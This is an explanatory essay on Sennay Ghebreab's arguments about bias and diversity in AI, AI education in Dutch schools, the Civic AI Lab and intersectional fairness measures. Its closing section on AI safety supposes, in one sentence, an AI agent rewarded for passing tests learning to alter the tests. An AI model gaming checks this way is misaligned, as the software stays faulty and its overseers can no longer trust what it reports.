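# Sennay Ghebreab on diversity and inclusion in AI research, education and development

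## Why Ghebreab says AI for everyone must be made by everyone

Sennay Ghebreab is a Dutch computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) mirrors and deepens social inequality, and how people could use AI to reduce it. He earned his doctorate in 2001 in medical imaging and computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. After about three years at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, he returned to the University of Amsterdam, where he has worked since 2005 in informatics, in psychology and as head of social sciences at Amsterdam University College. Much of his research in those years compared how brains and machines process images. On 1 March 2023, the university appointed him to its chair in Socially Intelligent AI, his term for AI that helps people understand and cooperate with one another. He also founded and directs the Civic AI Lab, which the university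 runs with public partners.

Since at least 2019, Ghebreab has argued that AI will serve everyone ("AI for all") only if people from every part of society help make it, which he calls "AI by all". His argument starts with how machines learn.

### How bias gets into a model

Many AI systems learn from labelled examples. Someone collects pictures and labels each one "cow" or "not cow", and an algorithm adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. The model comes to rely on whatever features best separate the two groups, without anyone specifying what a cow looks like.

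In a September 2019 interview with Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, Ghebreab pointed out that people take similar shortcuts. We recognise a cow quickly and crudely, partly from the grassy colours and textures around it, because cows tend to stand in meadows. He calls this a learned prejudice, and a useful one, since the brain cannot store and process everything we see. The shortcut is also fragile, because a model that relied on the grass would have trouble recognising a cow in a barn.

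The shortcut does more damage when the model sorts people. Bias here means a systematic error in a system's outputs that disadvantages some groups of people. In *Artificial Intelligence Threat or Opportunity?*, a keynote he gave in May 2022 for the Dutch equality organisation WOMEN Inc., Ghebreab replaced "cow" with "suitable candidate" and listed what can go wrong. The data may leave groups out or reflect past discrimination. The labels may be outdated or unfair. If earlier recruiters preferred men, then "suitable" partly means "male", and the model will learn that too. The model itself may also be wrong for the task. Deleting a sensitive field from the data does not remove the bias, because other fields can stand in for it. His example was the postcode, which often tracks race closely.

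Labels can also mislead when every entry is correct. Ghebreab described such a case in Innovation Origins' *Combating inequality of opportunity through proper utilization of AI* (2020). An American algorithm estimated patients' health risks from the past cost of their care, and doctors' referrals depended on the score. The cost data were accurate, but someone had decided to use them as a measure of sickness. Segregation and discrimination had led to less spending on black patients' care, so black patients who were just as sick as white ones got lower scores and less access to care.

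Decisions like these are why the keynote went beyond data, labels and models. Ghebreab told his audience to ask who designs, develops, deploys and monitors an algorithm, and what their personal and professional backgrounds are. He also wanted to know why they build it, and whether the citizens it affects have any part in designing it or in finding and correcting its errors.

Ghebreab has experienced such an error himself. He told Computable that one evening in 2005 he and a group of fellow students were leaving the university through a revolving door with an image-recognition camera. The door turned for his white companions but not for him. Ghebreab, who has dark skin, thinks the makers had probably fed the system only pictures of white people. A dark-skinned developer would have found the fault on first trying the door, so the story is about who builds a system as well as the data it uses.

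It is hard to tell from a single incident whether software is biased. During the pandemic, a black master's student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had trouble getting into her online exams when Proctorio, an anti-cheating program, did not recognise her face. She suspected that her complexion was the cause. According to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the university had not discriminated against her by using the software, but had done so in handling her complaint. Confirming bias usually requires testing the software on many faces.

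### From "for all" to "by all"

In the 2019 interview, Ghebreab expected the supply of ready-made algorithms to grow and people with no technical training to use them. He welcomed that, but he also saw a risk of improper and unfair use because, in his view, people seldom think critically about algorithms or ask how applying a given method to a given dataset will affect different people. He therefore argued that AI should always be made by teams that combine different kinds of expertise and different backgrounds, especially when its makers advertise it as being for everyone or for the social good. His mantra, as he calls it, is "ai for all cannot be without ai by all".

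Ghebreab does not fully explain why the scarcity of critical thinking calls for mixed teams, since training existing developers better could also address it. His argument needs the further premise that people with different lives and skills notice different faults, so that no amount of training gives a uniform team the same view as a mixed one. The revolving door example makes that premise plausible but does not show how often it holds.

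In a shorter news item on the same interview, Computable listed inclusive development teams as one way to prevent applications that exclude groups, along with attention to civil rights from the start and a very critical look at labels. Ghebreab told the University of Amsterdam (2021) that he was certain institutions would have had fewer problems, such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, if they had done more through co-creation.

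Co-creation means designing a technology together with the people it is meant for, from defining the problem to testing the result. It goes further than hiring a mixed team of developers, because it also includes people who may never write code. The keynote's example of good practice was V.I.C.T.O.R.Y., a tool that reads job advertisements and suggests improvements. It involved youth panels from vocational, higher professional and university education. The tool flags gendered job titles, missing salaries and any demand for work experience. It also warns the writer when more than 5 per cent of the words have 15 letters or more, which an experienced recruiter might well overlook.

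Ghebreab does not expect companies to make AI fair to everyone on their own. He told Computable that their revenue depends on customers, and that a customer is not the same as a citizen with a right to equal treatment. He found it hard to imagine Google, Facebook or Twitter changing their business models to serve all groups more fairly. He therefore thought supervision should fall to government, but that government was poorly equipped for it. In his view, it lacked the technical capacity and staff diversity to use and regulate AI fairly, and was possibly running discriminatory algorithms itself.

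One of Ghebreab's keynote slides put women at under 20 per cent of the workforce and minorities at under 5 per cent, without naming a country or a source. Official statistics from the Netherlands support the figure for women. PTvT's *ICT in cijfers 2020* (2020), which draws on data from Statistics Netherlands, reports that women held 16 per cent of Dutch ICT jobs in 2019, or 62,000 out of 386,000. Their number had risen by 72 per cent since 2013. The share may have changed since 2019, because the Dutch ICT workforce grew by 39 per cent between then and 2023, according to *Factsheet ICT* from the employment agency UWV.

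In newer figures for the whole European Union, women made up 19.5 per cent of ICT specialists in 2024, according to EU Reporter, which cites Eurostat. They were 16.6 per cent of employed people with an ICT education in 2025, and their number in that group had fallen by 2.6 per cent in a year, according to The Brussels Times' *ICT education sees EU progress in quantity but declines in equality*. All these counts cover ICT in general, so the figure for people who build AI could differ. They also break people down only by sex, so they can't be used to check his number for minorities.

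### Who has to make the effort

In the 2020 interview with Innovation Origins, Ghebreab said that minority groups that algorithms do not yet represent must also take some responsibility. He reasoned that only those who take part can make sure that algorithms are used in their interest.

The obvious objection is that this asks the people harmed by a system to help fix it. A family that a faulty system has singled out for investigation did not choose the system and usually did not know it existed. The family would have to spend time learning about algorithms and sitting on panels, while the agency that bought the system would not. The agency would also have an excuse if few people turned up, because it could blame them for their own absence. Ghebreab's basic point is sound, since outsiders do tend to guess wrong about what a community needs. But it is fair to ask people to take part only if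 they have a real opportunity to do so, and other people control most of that opportunity.

In the same interview, Ghebreab said the government was responsible for adding AI to the basic school curriculum, so that knowledge of it would not remain limited to a few groups. He also criticised the lack of oversight over how developers build algorithms and how organisations use them.

By 2026 he was demanding much more. He was a member of the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which advises the Dutch government, and co-chaired its subcommittee on data-driven profiling with Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University. Such profiling selects citizens for checks because data about them match a pattern. In the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), he explained the subcommittee's conclusion that agencies should halt their current profiling and use random samples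 or, where possible, check everyone. If the government still wants to profile, it must first show that the method works and does not discriminate.

The commission's report, *Principes voor profilering* (2026), supports his 2019 complaint about capacity. It finds that agencies still cannot put the required safeguards into practice, and cites a parliamentary inquiry that found the data protection authority short of staff. It also states that technical corrections to a model cannot by themselves remove the risk of discrimination.

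This changes the argument as well as its tone. In 2020 excluded people had to come forward so that algorithms would work for them, whereas the 2026 proposal puts the burden of proof on the state, and citizens need not do anything to be safe from a bad profile. The proposal also raises the possibility, which "AI by all" leaves in the background, that some systems should not be built, whoever is on the team. By the summer the Dutch government had not committed itself, telling parliament that it was about to start preparing its response to the commission's final report and could not yet say when or in what form it would reply.

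### Whether the makers' background changes the result

"AI by all" can stand for three different claims. The first is that mixed teams build less biased systems. The second is that they notice more faults, whether or not anyone repairs them. The third is that people are owed a part in making the systems that govern their lives, whatever the effect on quality. Ghebreab moves freely between these claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

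Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) report the most direct test of the claim about less biased systems in *Biased Programmers?*. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths performance from the biographical details on a job application, and to apply it to 20,000 new people whose real test results the researchers had. About four fifths of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One received training data from a skewed sample of people, as often happens in practice, and another received data without that flaw. The other two received the skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also received a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample. To detect discrimination, the researchers also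 had the programs score applicants who were identical except for their gender.

Skewed data caused most of the bias. Contrary to expectation, Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that, among the engineers, women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. The VentureBeat headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias* conflicts with the paper's own summary.

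The experiment did find one advantage in mixing. Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, and this was clearest for gender. If two equally accurate programs each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of their predictions has an error variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) but doesn't reduce it when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). Two men's errors were more likely to be correlated, so averaging a man's program with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's. This supports mixed teams as a way to improve accuracy, but averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that both programs have learned from the same data.

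This result is awkward for Ghebreab's position, but less damaging than it looks. Only about 5 per cent of the engineers, some twenty people, were Black or Latino, too few to reveal anything but a large difference. More importantly, the engineers worked alone, on data and a goal that the researchers had chosen for them. A developer's background, if it matters, probably matters most earlier, when a team decides which data to collect, what the labels should represent and whether to build the system at all. The study gives good reason to doubt that a more varied group of programmers will write fairer code from the same bad data, but it did not test how background affects those earlier decisions.

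A newer, much smaller experiment looks at that early stage. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) paired 54 software students at random and asked each pair to rank 24 proposed features for a bank's AI lending system. Eight features promoted equal treatment, eight risked discrimination (for instance, extra scrutiny for applicants from low-income neighbourhoods) and eight were neutral. Afterwards the students filled in an anonymous form about themselves. Thirteen of the 27 pairs included at least one person who identified as LGBTQIA+.

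The thirteen mixed pairs rejected more of the risky features outright, 5.23 on average against 4.29, but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, 1.69 against 2.21. Together these counts make up the overall fairness score behind the paper's title, 6.92 against 6.50 out of a possible 16, a gap of less than half a feature per pair. The researchers considered the sample too small to test the difference statistically. They also chose to divide the pairs by sexual orientation only after the sessions, because it happened to produce groups of similar size. The pattern for risky features fits the idea that mixed teams are quicker to spot harm and deserves a larger trial, but in a sample this small it could easily be chance.

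For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 professionals from four AI teams at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal, whose projects ranged from education to facial recognition. The interviewees said that diversity helped them identify bias and brought empathy into the work, among other benefits. Their accounts suggest that diversity might help when a colleague questions an assumption that everyone else shares. But the researchers collected opinions from teams that were willing to discuss the subject, and did not measure bias in the systems those teams built.

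There is some weak evidence that mixed teams notice more, and less evidence that they build less biased systems. None of these three studies compared complete systems built from scratch by mixed and uniform teams, which would be needed to settle the matter. Ghebreab's certainty that co-creation would have reduced the harm of the benefits scandal goes well beyond this evidence. He may still be right, because co-creation involves the affected people themselves, and all three studies looked only at developers or students training to become developers.

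The claim about justice does not depend on any of these numbers. In his inaugural lecture, *Infinity, Kaleidoscopy and Society* (2023), Ghebreab called for citizens to be actively involved in the design, development, deployment and improvement of AI, and objected to treating them as a nuisance. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme similarly counts room for participation among the requirements of democratic government, and notes that the groups that profiling affects most often have little influence on how agencies develop, use and evaluate it. If "AI for all" includes having a say, then "AI by all" follows almost by definition, and even a flawless system built by a uniform team would fall short. This version of the mantra is the easiest to defend, but it also requires more than the others. A company could meet the demand for a team that notices more problems by hiring a few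 engineers with different backgrounds. Those engineers would have no mandate to speak for anyone else, and the people whose benefits, loans or school places depend on the system would have no more say in it than before.

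## Teaching AI to children and students of every background

People can hardly have a say in AI systems if they do not know what these systems do. Ghebreab has been teaching children and students about AI since about 2008, and he wants the Dutch state to make sure every child learns about it.

### His own teaching

In an interview with the University of Amsterdam after he became a professor, Ghebreab said that he began teaching AI in primary schools around 2008 and still does so occasionally. He told Computable in 2019 that he taught groups 7 and 8, the last two years of Dutch primary school, for pupils aged about ten to twelve, and also visited secondary schools. His impression as a visiting teacher was that young people pick up AI quickly and well, but he gave neither interviewer any details of what his pupils remembered afterwards.

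In 2009 Ghebreab set up the course Information, Communication and Cognition at Amsterdam University College. In his inaugural lecture, he said it led to a decade of undergraduate teaching on how bias arises in brains, societies and computers. The first students could hardly believe that a machine might be prejudiced, and they did not want to see that they too discriminated on the basis of assumptions and labels. By his account to Computable, they changed their minds only when he introduced them to machine learning and showed them how data that people have misread and mislabelled lead to false assumptions in a model.

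He had no comparison class, and public opinion was shifting in the same years. By 2019, he said, people had come to accept that machines make mistakes because humans feed them discriminatory data. Still, the practical work plausibly helped, because a student who has labelled the examples herself and then watches the model repeat her mistakes will find it hard to keep believing that machines are neutral.

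Ghebreab told the University of Amsterdam in 2021 that around 2010 he had decided to put his energy into the next generation instead of his own research. He taught about the brain, social networks and AI, and it took a few years before students began to connect the three subjects. By 2021 he was also directing the university's master's programme in Information Studies.

A master's programme reaches few people, and Ghebreab has also looked for other audiences. When a Google app categorised black people as monkeys in 2015, he used the publicity to give a spoken column called "What computers can teach us about discrimination". More recently he gave an interview to a hip-hop podcast, which he said reaches "a completely different, vast group of young people".

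### The comparison with reading

In the 2020 interview with Innovation Origins, Ghebreab argued for teaching everyone about AI. Some parts of society can find out how algorithms work and others cannot, and he expected this inequality to grow if nobody acted. He compared knowledge of AI to reading and writing, because people need it to take part in a digital world. He later told the University of Amsterdam that two hundred years ago people asked why they needed to learn to read. He thought that in a hundred years people might find it just as strange that anyone around 2024 considered algorithmic thinking, or even coding, unimportant.

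The comparison explains why Ghebreab wants to start with children. An adult who knows nothing about AI may not see a reason to look for a course, but primary schools teach nearly all children, whatever their parents know. Speaking to the University of Amsterdam in 2021, he complained that other countries put much more emphasis on teaching children about AI. He said an early start brings all demographic groups into contact with the subject, which "AI by all" requires.

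The comparison is less helpful for deciding what children should learn. People can't use a book without reading it, but most use a search engine without knowing how it ranks pages. Knowledge of AI is more like the ability to read a contract, because people can sign without it but won't notice a clause that harms them. Ghebreab also moves between "AI awareness", algorithmic thinking and coding, which make very different demands on a school. A teacher can raise awareness in a few lessons, whereas coding takes years of practice and a teacher who can program.

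### Voluntary courses and the Finnish example

Ghebreab counts the Dutch National AI Course among the good initiatives. According to the Utrecht arts university HKU (2026), the foundation Stichting Lowercase develops this free course in general versions and in versions for particular industries or population groups.

The foundation FutureNL worked with the National AI Course to make a children's version, with five free lessons for pupils aged ten to fifteen. Computable reported that hundreds of primary schools would start using the lessons on 4 September. Queen Máxima was to attend the first lesson at a village school in Toldijk, according to NL Times' *Maxima to launch country's first AI course for kids* (2019). The telecom company KPN later reported more than 15,000 enrolments in the student version, aimed mainly at 13- to 15-year-olds.

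That total does not show who the students were, which matters for Ghebreab's argument. Schools choose whether to offer the lessons, and those with an enthusiastic teacher are more likely to do so. Voluntary courses could therefore widen the gap he worries about, even while teaching thousands of children.

In 2020 he described Finland as the European leader, with a national AI course that had existed since 2015 and was open to everyone. Innovation Origins does not name the course, but the description fits Elements of AI, apart from the date. FCAI's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics* dates the launch to 2018, and the University of Helsinki's *Finland is challenging the entire world to understand AI* gives the month as May. The university and the technology firm Reaktor wanted to teach the basics to one per cent of Finns, about 54,000 people, and the university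 reports that they succeeded. Nearly 90,000 people from 80 countries enrolled in the first four months.

The kind of course matters more than the wrong date. Elements of AI is a free, voluntary online course created by a university and a company, much like the Dutch initiatives that Ghebreab thought insufficient. The Finnish state did play a larger part. According to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*, the course started with funding from the economics ministry, and Finland offered it to all Europeans during its EU presidency in 2019. By 2021 Dutch people could take it through the NL AI Coalition, as Tilburg University's *Free course on basic AI knowledge by NL AI Coalition* (2021) announced. Finland is thus a good example of a government funding adult education in AI, but its course does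 not support the demand for compulsory school lessons.

### AI in the Dutch curriculum

On compulsory lessons the Netherlands is now doing much of what Ghebreab asked for. Dutch schools work towards core objectives (*kerndoelen*), which set out in law what pupils should learn or experience, while schools decide how to teach it. The previous set dated from 2006. In 2022 the education ministry asked SLO, the national curriculum institute, to revise it, and digital literacy became a subject of its own. SLO's *Definitieve conceptkerndoelen digitale geletterdheid* (2025) includes AI at both primary and secondary level:

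| Pupils | What they do under the AI objective |
|---|---|
| Primary school | Describe the elements of an AI system and how its behaviour resembles human behaviour; recognise common AI systems around them; interact with AI responsibly |
| First years of secondary school | Describe how the quality of data affects an AI system's results; distinguish rule-based from statistical systems; recognise AI that companies and governments use; interact with AI critically; experiment with training a system |
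| Extra for havo and vwo | Describe machine learning, expert systems and common ways of training AI; reflect on what AI can and cannot do |

Pupils at both levels also learn to program, so the objectives go beyond awareness. They will now experiment with training a system in their early teens, which is close to what changed the minds of Ghebreab's undergraduates.

The learning objectives cover Ghebreab's main subject, discrimination by machines, less directly. In digital literacy, primary pupils learn that results depend on where data come from and whether the data are correct and complete. In citizenship, another new subject, they learn to recognise stereotyping and discrimination. The digital literacy objectives come closest to connecting these topics where pupils explore how technology affects social inclusion. A good teacher can make the connection, but Ghebreab's students, who were several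 years older, did not make it without help.

The last row of the table raises a question of fairness, because children heading for higher education are taught more about AI than the rest. Dutch children go into different types of secondary school at about twelve: vmbo prepares them for vocational training, havo for higher professional education and vwo for university. All of them explore the possibilities and limitations of AI, but only havo and vwo pupils have to study how machine learning works in more depth. SLO added extras like this to prepare pupils for the upper years, where they can choose informatics.

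The objectives apply to nearly all children in the European Netherlands, including pupils in special education who are heading for further study. SLO has been developing adapted objectives for children with severe learning difficulties or multiple disabilities. The draft in its *Functionele kerndoelen digitale geletterdheid* also includes one on AI. Schools in the Caribbean Netherlands will follow later.

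None of this binds schools yet. The new act, printed in the official gazette Staatsblad (2026), lists digital literacy among the subjects of primary education. Staatsblad's *Besluit van 10 juni 2026, houdende vaststelling van het tijdstip van inwerkingtreding* (2026) sets 1 August 2027 as the date that part takes effect, with a transition period until 1 August 2031. The government submitted the detailed objectives to parliament in October 2026 (1848.nl, *Ontwerpbesluit vernieuwde kerndoelen overige leergebieden*, 2026). An earlier draft, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Besluit vernieuwde kerndoelen overige leergebieden*, would let primary schools keep using the old objectives until the transition ends, when a child who was ten at the time Ghebreab spoke to Innovation Origins will be 20 or 21.

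Schools also have more urgent problems. Dutch reading scores fell steeply in PISA 2025, the international test of fifteen-year-olds, to below the average of all participating countries, according to a letter to parliament in 1848.nl's *Versterkingsagenda Taal en andere basisvaardigheden* (2026). The renewal of the objectives is on schedule, but van Arendonk reported in *Versterkingsagenda moet doelen basisvaardigheden alsnog halen* (2026) that the country had missed its interim targets for basic skills. The government's new plan puts language first. The letter counts digital skills among the basics, but a school struggling to teach reading has little reason to start on AI before 2031.

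This also weakens the comparison with literacy. Few people in the Netherlands doubt that children should learn to read, and the law requires schools to teach it, but many children still read badly. In Gore-Langton's *Schools return as new Dutch and maths targets become law* (2026), the education researcher Ilja Cornelisz argues that ambitious objectives matter but that teachers also need professional autonomy, reliable knowledge and support. For AI, a subject many teachers never studied, providing these may be harder than setting the objectives.

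### From the classroom to the profession

Ghebreab hopes that early lessons will also change who makes AI. For that to happen, a child taught at the age of ten would still have to become interested, choose the right subjects, enrol in a degree, and then find and keep a job in the field. He cites no study in these interviews that followed pupils along that path, and he gives no figures for the sex or background of students in the master's programme he directs.

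Lessons for everyone can bring more people into a profession without making it more diverse. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are equal numbers of girls and boys, and that 2 in 100 girls and 8 in 100 boys go into computing. Women then make up 20 per cent of newcomers. If lessons raise both rates by half, to 3 and 12 in 100, more women enter the field, but their share is still 20 per cent. It rises only if the lessons increase girls' rate by a larger factor than boys'.

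That is most likely when the lessons give a group something other groups already had. A child whose parents know nothing about computers, at a school that would never have chosen the National AI Course, gains more from a compulsory lesson than a programmer's child does. The argument is therefore most convincing for differences of income and parental education. It is weaker for the shortage of women in ICT, because girls mostly attend the same schools as boys, so unequal access to lessons can explain only a small part of that gap.

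The long transition offers a way to test his claim. If some schools start in 2027 and others wait until 2031, researchers could measure the change in the share of pupils who choose informatics at the early schools, by sex and family background, and subtract the change at the late schools over the same years. This would cancel out lasting differences between the schools, but not the effect of, for example, a keen new teacher who both persuades a school to start early and inspires its pupils. The effect on university enrolment would take longer to appear, since a child who is ten in 2027 will not choose a degree until about 2035.

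The lessons may be worth having even if they never change the make-up of the profession. Most children will not become developers, but nearly all of them will deal with agencies, employers and banks that use AI. SLO justifies the subject mainly as a way to help citizens be self-reliant and influence a digital society, with careers as a smaller theme in secondary school. Someone who knows that a model can learn from skewed data can ask what data an agency used, and can contribute more to a citizens' panel that helps design a system. To get an answer, they also need the agency to disclose that it uses a model.

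If this is the main reason for the lessons, the extra material for havo and vwo pupils is hard to defend. A future benefits claimant needs to understand how a model learns and where it fails as much as a future computer science student does, and vmbo pupils may never have another teacher who explains it to them.

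## The Civic AI Lab and the call for citizens as a third partner

In 2019 Ghebreab was looking for money to build AI with citizens in mind. The Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a Dutch network of research labs, then had nine labs, nearly all set up with companies. The partner paid, and PhD students spent four or five years on a problem it had brought, such as financial technology for the bank ING. Ghebreab told Computable that he was talking to governments, municipalities and corporate foundations, and that it was time for those who found the subject important to invest in it.

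### A lab paid for with public money

He had hoped to start the lab at the end of 2019. According to Computable, one funder withdrew at the last moment, so he could not pay for the five PhD students that ICAI requires of every lab. The Ministry of the Interior then agreed to cover part of the cost, and the Civic AI Lab opened online on 10 December 2020, Human Rights Day. Its other partners are the City of Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU).

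The lab had about €3 million for four years. In University of Amsterdam's *Municipality, VU and UvA open lab for social AI* (2020), the contributions were €1.5 million from that university, €900,000 from the VU and €400,000 from the city, so the two universities supplied about four fifths of the total. Each PhD student worked in one field:

| Field | What the project set out to do |
|---|---|
| Education | Find fairer ways to divide money among schools and pupils |
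| Welfare | Explain why obesity is more common in some neighbourhoods than in others |
| Environment | Use street images to map inequality in health, education, crime and income |
| Mobility | Combine transport data with residents' social background to find groups with poor access to transport |
| Health | Combine birth and youth healthcare data to find factors that predict health |

Ghebreab told Silicon Canals in December 2020 that the lab had picked the projects with the city, which also supplied data. ICAI expected the students to work partly at the municipality, to get better data and understand the questions behind them. Ghebreab called this co-creation between the partners and the scientific institutions. This is narrower than co-creation with the people affected, because it includes a health official who holds the obesity data but not an overweight child's parents.

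The lab has continued beyond its first four years. In October 2024 the University of Amsterdam reported talks with aldermen from Amsterdam and Rotterdam about a "Civic AI Lab 2.0". The university's *Sennay Ghebreab to drive community-centered AI innovation in newly funded NWA project* (2025) names the lab as a participant in URRRRRban, a new €3.1 million research project on city policy. In 2026 ICAI's *Civic AI Lab* still listed the same four partners and five fields.

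### What parents tell the school-choice algorithm

One of the lab's earliest projects dealt with how Amsterdam assigns children to schools. Families rank the schools they want, and an algorithm allocates the places. As University of Amsterdam's *How can algorithms allocate school places fairly* (2026) explains, designers face a trade-off between better matches and honest choices. An invented example with three children and three schools, each with one place, shows why:

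| Child | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | X | Y | Z |
| Bilal | X | Z | Y |
| Cato | Y | X | Z |

Suppose the algorithm adds up how each child ranked the school they receive, and picks the assignment with the lowest total. It gives Anna X, Bilal Z and Cato Y, for a total of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. But if Bilal's parents guess how it works, they can falsely rank Z as his last choice. That assignment then totals 5, the same as giving Bilal X, Cato Y and Anna Z. If a coin toss decides between the two, Bilal has an even chance of getting X, his favourite, which would send Anna to the school she likes least. If he loses, he still gets Z, as he would have if his parents had been honest.

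A different algorithm could draw lots to decide who chooses first, then let each child take their favorite of the remaining schools. No child would then gain by lying. But if Bilal draws first and Anna second, Bilal takes X, Anna takes Y, and Cato gets his last choice. The total is 6, although another assignment would have given a total of 4.

Mayesha Tasnim, a PhD candidate in Ghebreab's research group, studied this problem in her thesis, *One-sided matching under strategic reporting*. She surveyed 140 Amsterdam parents and found that openness about the risks of misreporting can deter parents from trying it rather than teach them how. Parents were more cautious where competition for places was stronger. She also trained algorithms that balanced good matches with resistance to manipulation in ways that older methods could not.

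The survey result is useful to anyone who wants public algorithms to be open, because officials often fear that people will exploit what they learn. In a January 2025 talk, Verhagen (2025), the university's strategic liaison for the lab, said that the lab was also talking to parents in different parts of the city about whether the school-choice algorithm felt humane to them. These conversations can reveal complaints that a researcher would not think to measure, but they do not give parents a vote on which algorithm the schools use.

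### Measuring bias across two traits at once

In 2019 Ghebreab named differential fairness as one of the tools the lab would use to reveal and reduce discrimination. He traced the idea to Kimberlé Crenshaw, the American legal scholar who introduced the term intersectionality in the 1980s. Black women can face a disadvantage that does not show up among women as a whole or black people as a whole.

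The measure comes from Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*. Take any outcome y, such as admission to a university, and any two groups sᵢ and sⱼ defined by a combination of traits. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome and every pair of groups,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | sᵢ) / P(y | sⱼ) ≤ e^ε

The ratio compares the two groups' chances of the same outcome. If all groups have equal chances, every ratio is 1 and ε is 0. The larger ε is, the more the chances may differ.

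Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with admissions to an imaginary university, using numbers adapted from a medical dataset:

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

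American regulators use an 80 per cent rule, under which a success rate less than 80 per cent of another group's is evidence of adverse impact. Here gender A's rate is 94 per cent of gender B's, and race 2's is 82 per cent of race 1's, so the university passes the test for both traits. But someone who checks one trait at a time will miss that applicants of race 2 and gender B succeed at only 74 per cent of the rate of applicants of race 1 and gender A.

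Differential fairness also counts rejections, where the gap is much wider. The university turns away 31.3 per cent of the worst-off group and 6.9 per cent of the best-off, a ratio of 4.53, whose natural logarithm is ε = 1.51. For gender alone ε is 0.23, and for race alone it is 0.87. Foulds and colleagues prove that ε for a single trait cannot exceed ε for the combination, so limiting ε for the combination also protects women and black people as whole groups.

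Enforcing the limit is harder than calculating it. On census data, the strictest version of their method was right 81.1 per cent of the time, against 83.9 per cent for an ordinary model. Yet ε for its final yes-or-no decisions fell only from 2.12 to 1.60, so one group could still be about five times as likely as another to get some outcome.

The measure also involves a political judgement. Foulds and colleagues assume that differences in merit or risk between groups are largely the result of unfair treatment, so outcomes should be similar. Someone who thinks a difference has a legitimate cause will not want to remove it. For such cases, Foulds and colleagues offer a milder measure that counts only the unfairness the algorithm adds to what is already in the data. A city has to choose between the two measures before it can tell a programmer what to fix.

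### The infinity mirror and the kaleidoscope

Ghebreab's inaugural lecture on 15 December 2023 was about where such choices come from. He compared AI to a mirror because it learns from data about what people think and do. One of his examples came from the comedian Bassem Youssef, who had asked ChatGPT whether Israelis deserve to be free and whether Palestinians do. By Youssef's account, it answered yes to the first question and called the second complex. Ghebreab thought these answers reflected views that are dominant in the world but not necessarily right. In his view, a society that looked honestly at such reflections could examine itself, imagine something better and change.

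He did not think today's AI allowed this. He called AI an "infinity mirror", in which two parallel mirrors produce an endless row of ever smaller copies of the same object. One mirror is the public sector, particularly universities, and the other is the private sector, particularly big technology companies. Together they repeat the same opinions and behaviour. A kaleidoscope has three mirrors set at angles and produces new patterns. Ghebreab's third mirror is the civic sector, meaning citizens, communities and their organisations.

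The kaleidoscope image doesn't explain why citizens would see anything new. They hold the dominant views too, and Ghebreab complained in the lecture that misleading stories about migrants had just shaped a Dutch election. A panel that represented the electorate could bring those stories into the design of a system. His argument better supports including people whose experience differs from that of officials and engineers, such as those whom a system has wrongly flagged. But then someone has to choose which citizens to invite, and so far that has usually been an official or a researcher.

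Much of the theory comes from Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who wrote *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*. In Ghebreab's reading, oppression is a cycle in which children learn assumptions and roles from their families and schools, and the law, the media and other institutions then reinforce them. AI trained on the results continues the cycle. Freire criticised "banking education", in which teachers deposit knowledge in passive pupils, and "false generosity", help that leaves the causes of need untouched. He wanted people to analyse their own situation and act on it. Ghebreab drew on the educator Bobby Harro for the stages of breaking the cycle, which run from changing how people see themselves to making new habits routine.

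Freire's objection to well-meant help also explains why Ghebreab wants to move from AI for people to AI with people and even by people. Verhagen said in his talk that AI for people may do good but is top-down, AI with people means co-creation, and AI by people raises the question of who owns it. Ghebreab called AI with and by people the next frontier, and admitted that AI for people was still present in his own group.

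The lab's ownership only partly fits Ghebreab's model. Its partners are two universities, a city and a ministry, all of them public bodies, and the University of Amsterdam has described the lab as a "public-public cooperation". In the lecture's terms, the lab has kept big technology companies out but has not made the civic sector a partner. Public money frees the researchers from having to please customers. But the city helps to choose the questions, provides the data and runs many of the systems that a critical resident might want to investigate. Giving a tenants' association or a parents' organisation a vote on the budget would bring the lab closer to Ghebreab's model.

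### His criticism of AI safety

Ghebreab also used the lecture to criticise AI safety research. He described its central task as value alignment, which means making a machine's objectives and actions match human goals and intentions. He objected that human values include discrimination, polarisation and hate, so AI will do harm "despite and even because of" its alignment with them. He pointed to the European AI Act, provisionally agreed that week. He expected its ban on face recognition and abusive mass surveillance to make an exception for migration and border control. He argued that people should therefore first learn and align values with one another, and that machine alignment would follow as a "natural byproduct".

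He is right that obedience is not enough. A system that faithfully carries out a prejudiced agency's wishes is aligned with the agency but harms everyone it targets. But safety researchers also work on failures that nobody wanted. For example, everyone in a city might agree that an AI agent should repair faulty software. If the developers reward the agent whenever the software passes its tests, it could learn to alter the tests. The residents' agreement would not prevent this, so aligning machines takes more than getting people to agree.

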